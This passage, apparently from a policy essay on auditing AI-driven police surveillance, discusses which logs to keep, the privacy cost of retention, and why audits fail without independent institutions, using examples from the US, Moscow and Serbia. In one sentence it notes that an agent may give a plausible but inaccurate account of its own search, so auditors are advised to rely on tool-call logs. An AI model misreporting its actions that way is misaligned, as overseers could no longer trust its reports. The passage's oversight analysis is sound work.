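| Alerts that officers rejected as well as those they accepted | Whether officers really check the agent's work |
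| The model version, its settings and the supplier's own instructions | Whether an error came from the officer, the model or an update |
| The clips and files behind the answer | Whether the agent followed the right person |

Logs of typed instructions are already useful evidence. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that users of Flock's search by description have looked for people, such as "person on skateboard", as well as cars, and that some queries include a person's race or signs of political affiliation. The logs would not have shown this if users had only picked a reason from a preset menu.

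Rejected alerts would show how often officers overrule the system, but most systems have little reason to keep them unless a rule demands it.

The model version matters because a supplier can replace the model overnight, and the same instruction may then produce different alerts. Auditors would need to rerun old requests on the old model, so the contract should require the supplier to keep it available. Auditors should give more weight to the tool calls than to the agent's written explanation, because a model can produce a plausible but inaccurate account of a search.

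Keeping complete logs for accountability would also create a searchable record of everyone on the street. In the earlier 100,000-camera example, the captions alone would come to roughly 200 gigabytes of text a day, which is cheap to store. A safer rule would be to keep the captions that led to each alert and a small random sample of the rest, and to delete everything else when the video is deleted.

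### Audits without independent institutions

Almost all the evidence of misuse in the United States came from outside the police. Public records laws obliged towns to release logs, which journalists and campaigners read. New York's inspector general could publish findings that the police disliked, and an elected council could pass laws based on them. Without such institutions, even perfect logs would go unread.

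Audits also check conduct against existing rules, so they miss abuses that the rules allow. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement from its limits on handling, keeping and sharing such data, as Sania and colleagues note. If a Moscow officer puts someone on a watchlist for attending a rally and records that as the reason, an auditor would find the entry accurate and within the rules. Police chiefs might still use the log to catch officers who sell data, but they would have no reason to report searches they ordered themselves.

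According to CMS, none of the 11 African governments in the Institute of Development Studies report assessed the human rights risks before building its system. Serbia did produce an assessment, and because a regulator could reject it, the ministry could not declare the question settled. Jili warns in the same CMS summary that new laws can make matters worse by giving surveillance a legal basis. Audit rules pose a similar risk, because a government could cite a clean report by its own inspectors as proof that nothing is wrong.

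Records can be valuable even when no one will act on them yet. Moscow's courts are not known to have given any remedy to people flagged by Sfera, but court files preserved police testimony about its alerts. A buyer's parliament or a lender could require that a copy of the log go to a body outside the police, encrypted or held abroad if necessary. The police could still misuse the platform, but they could not erase the evidence.
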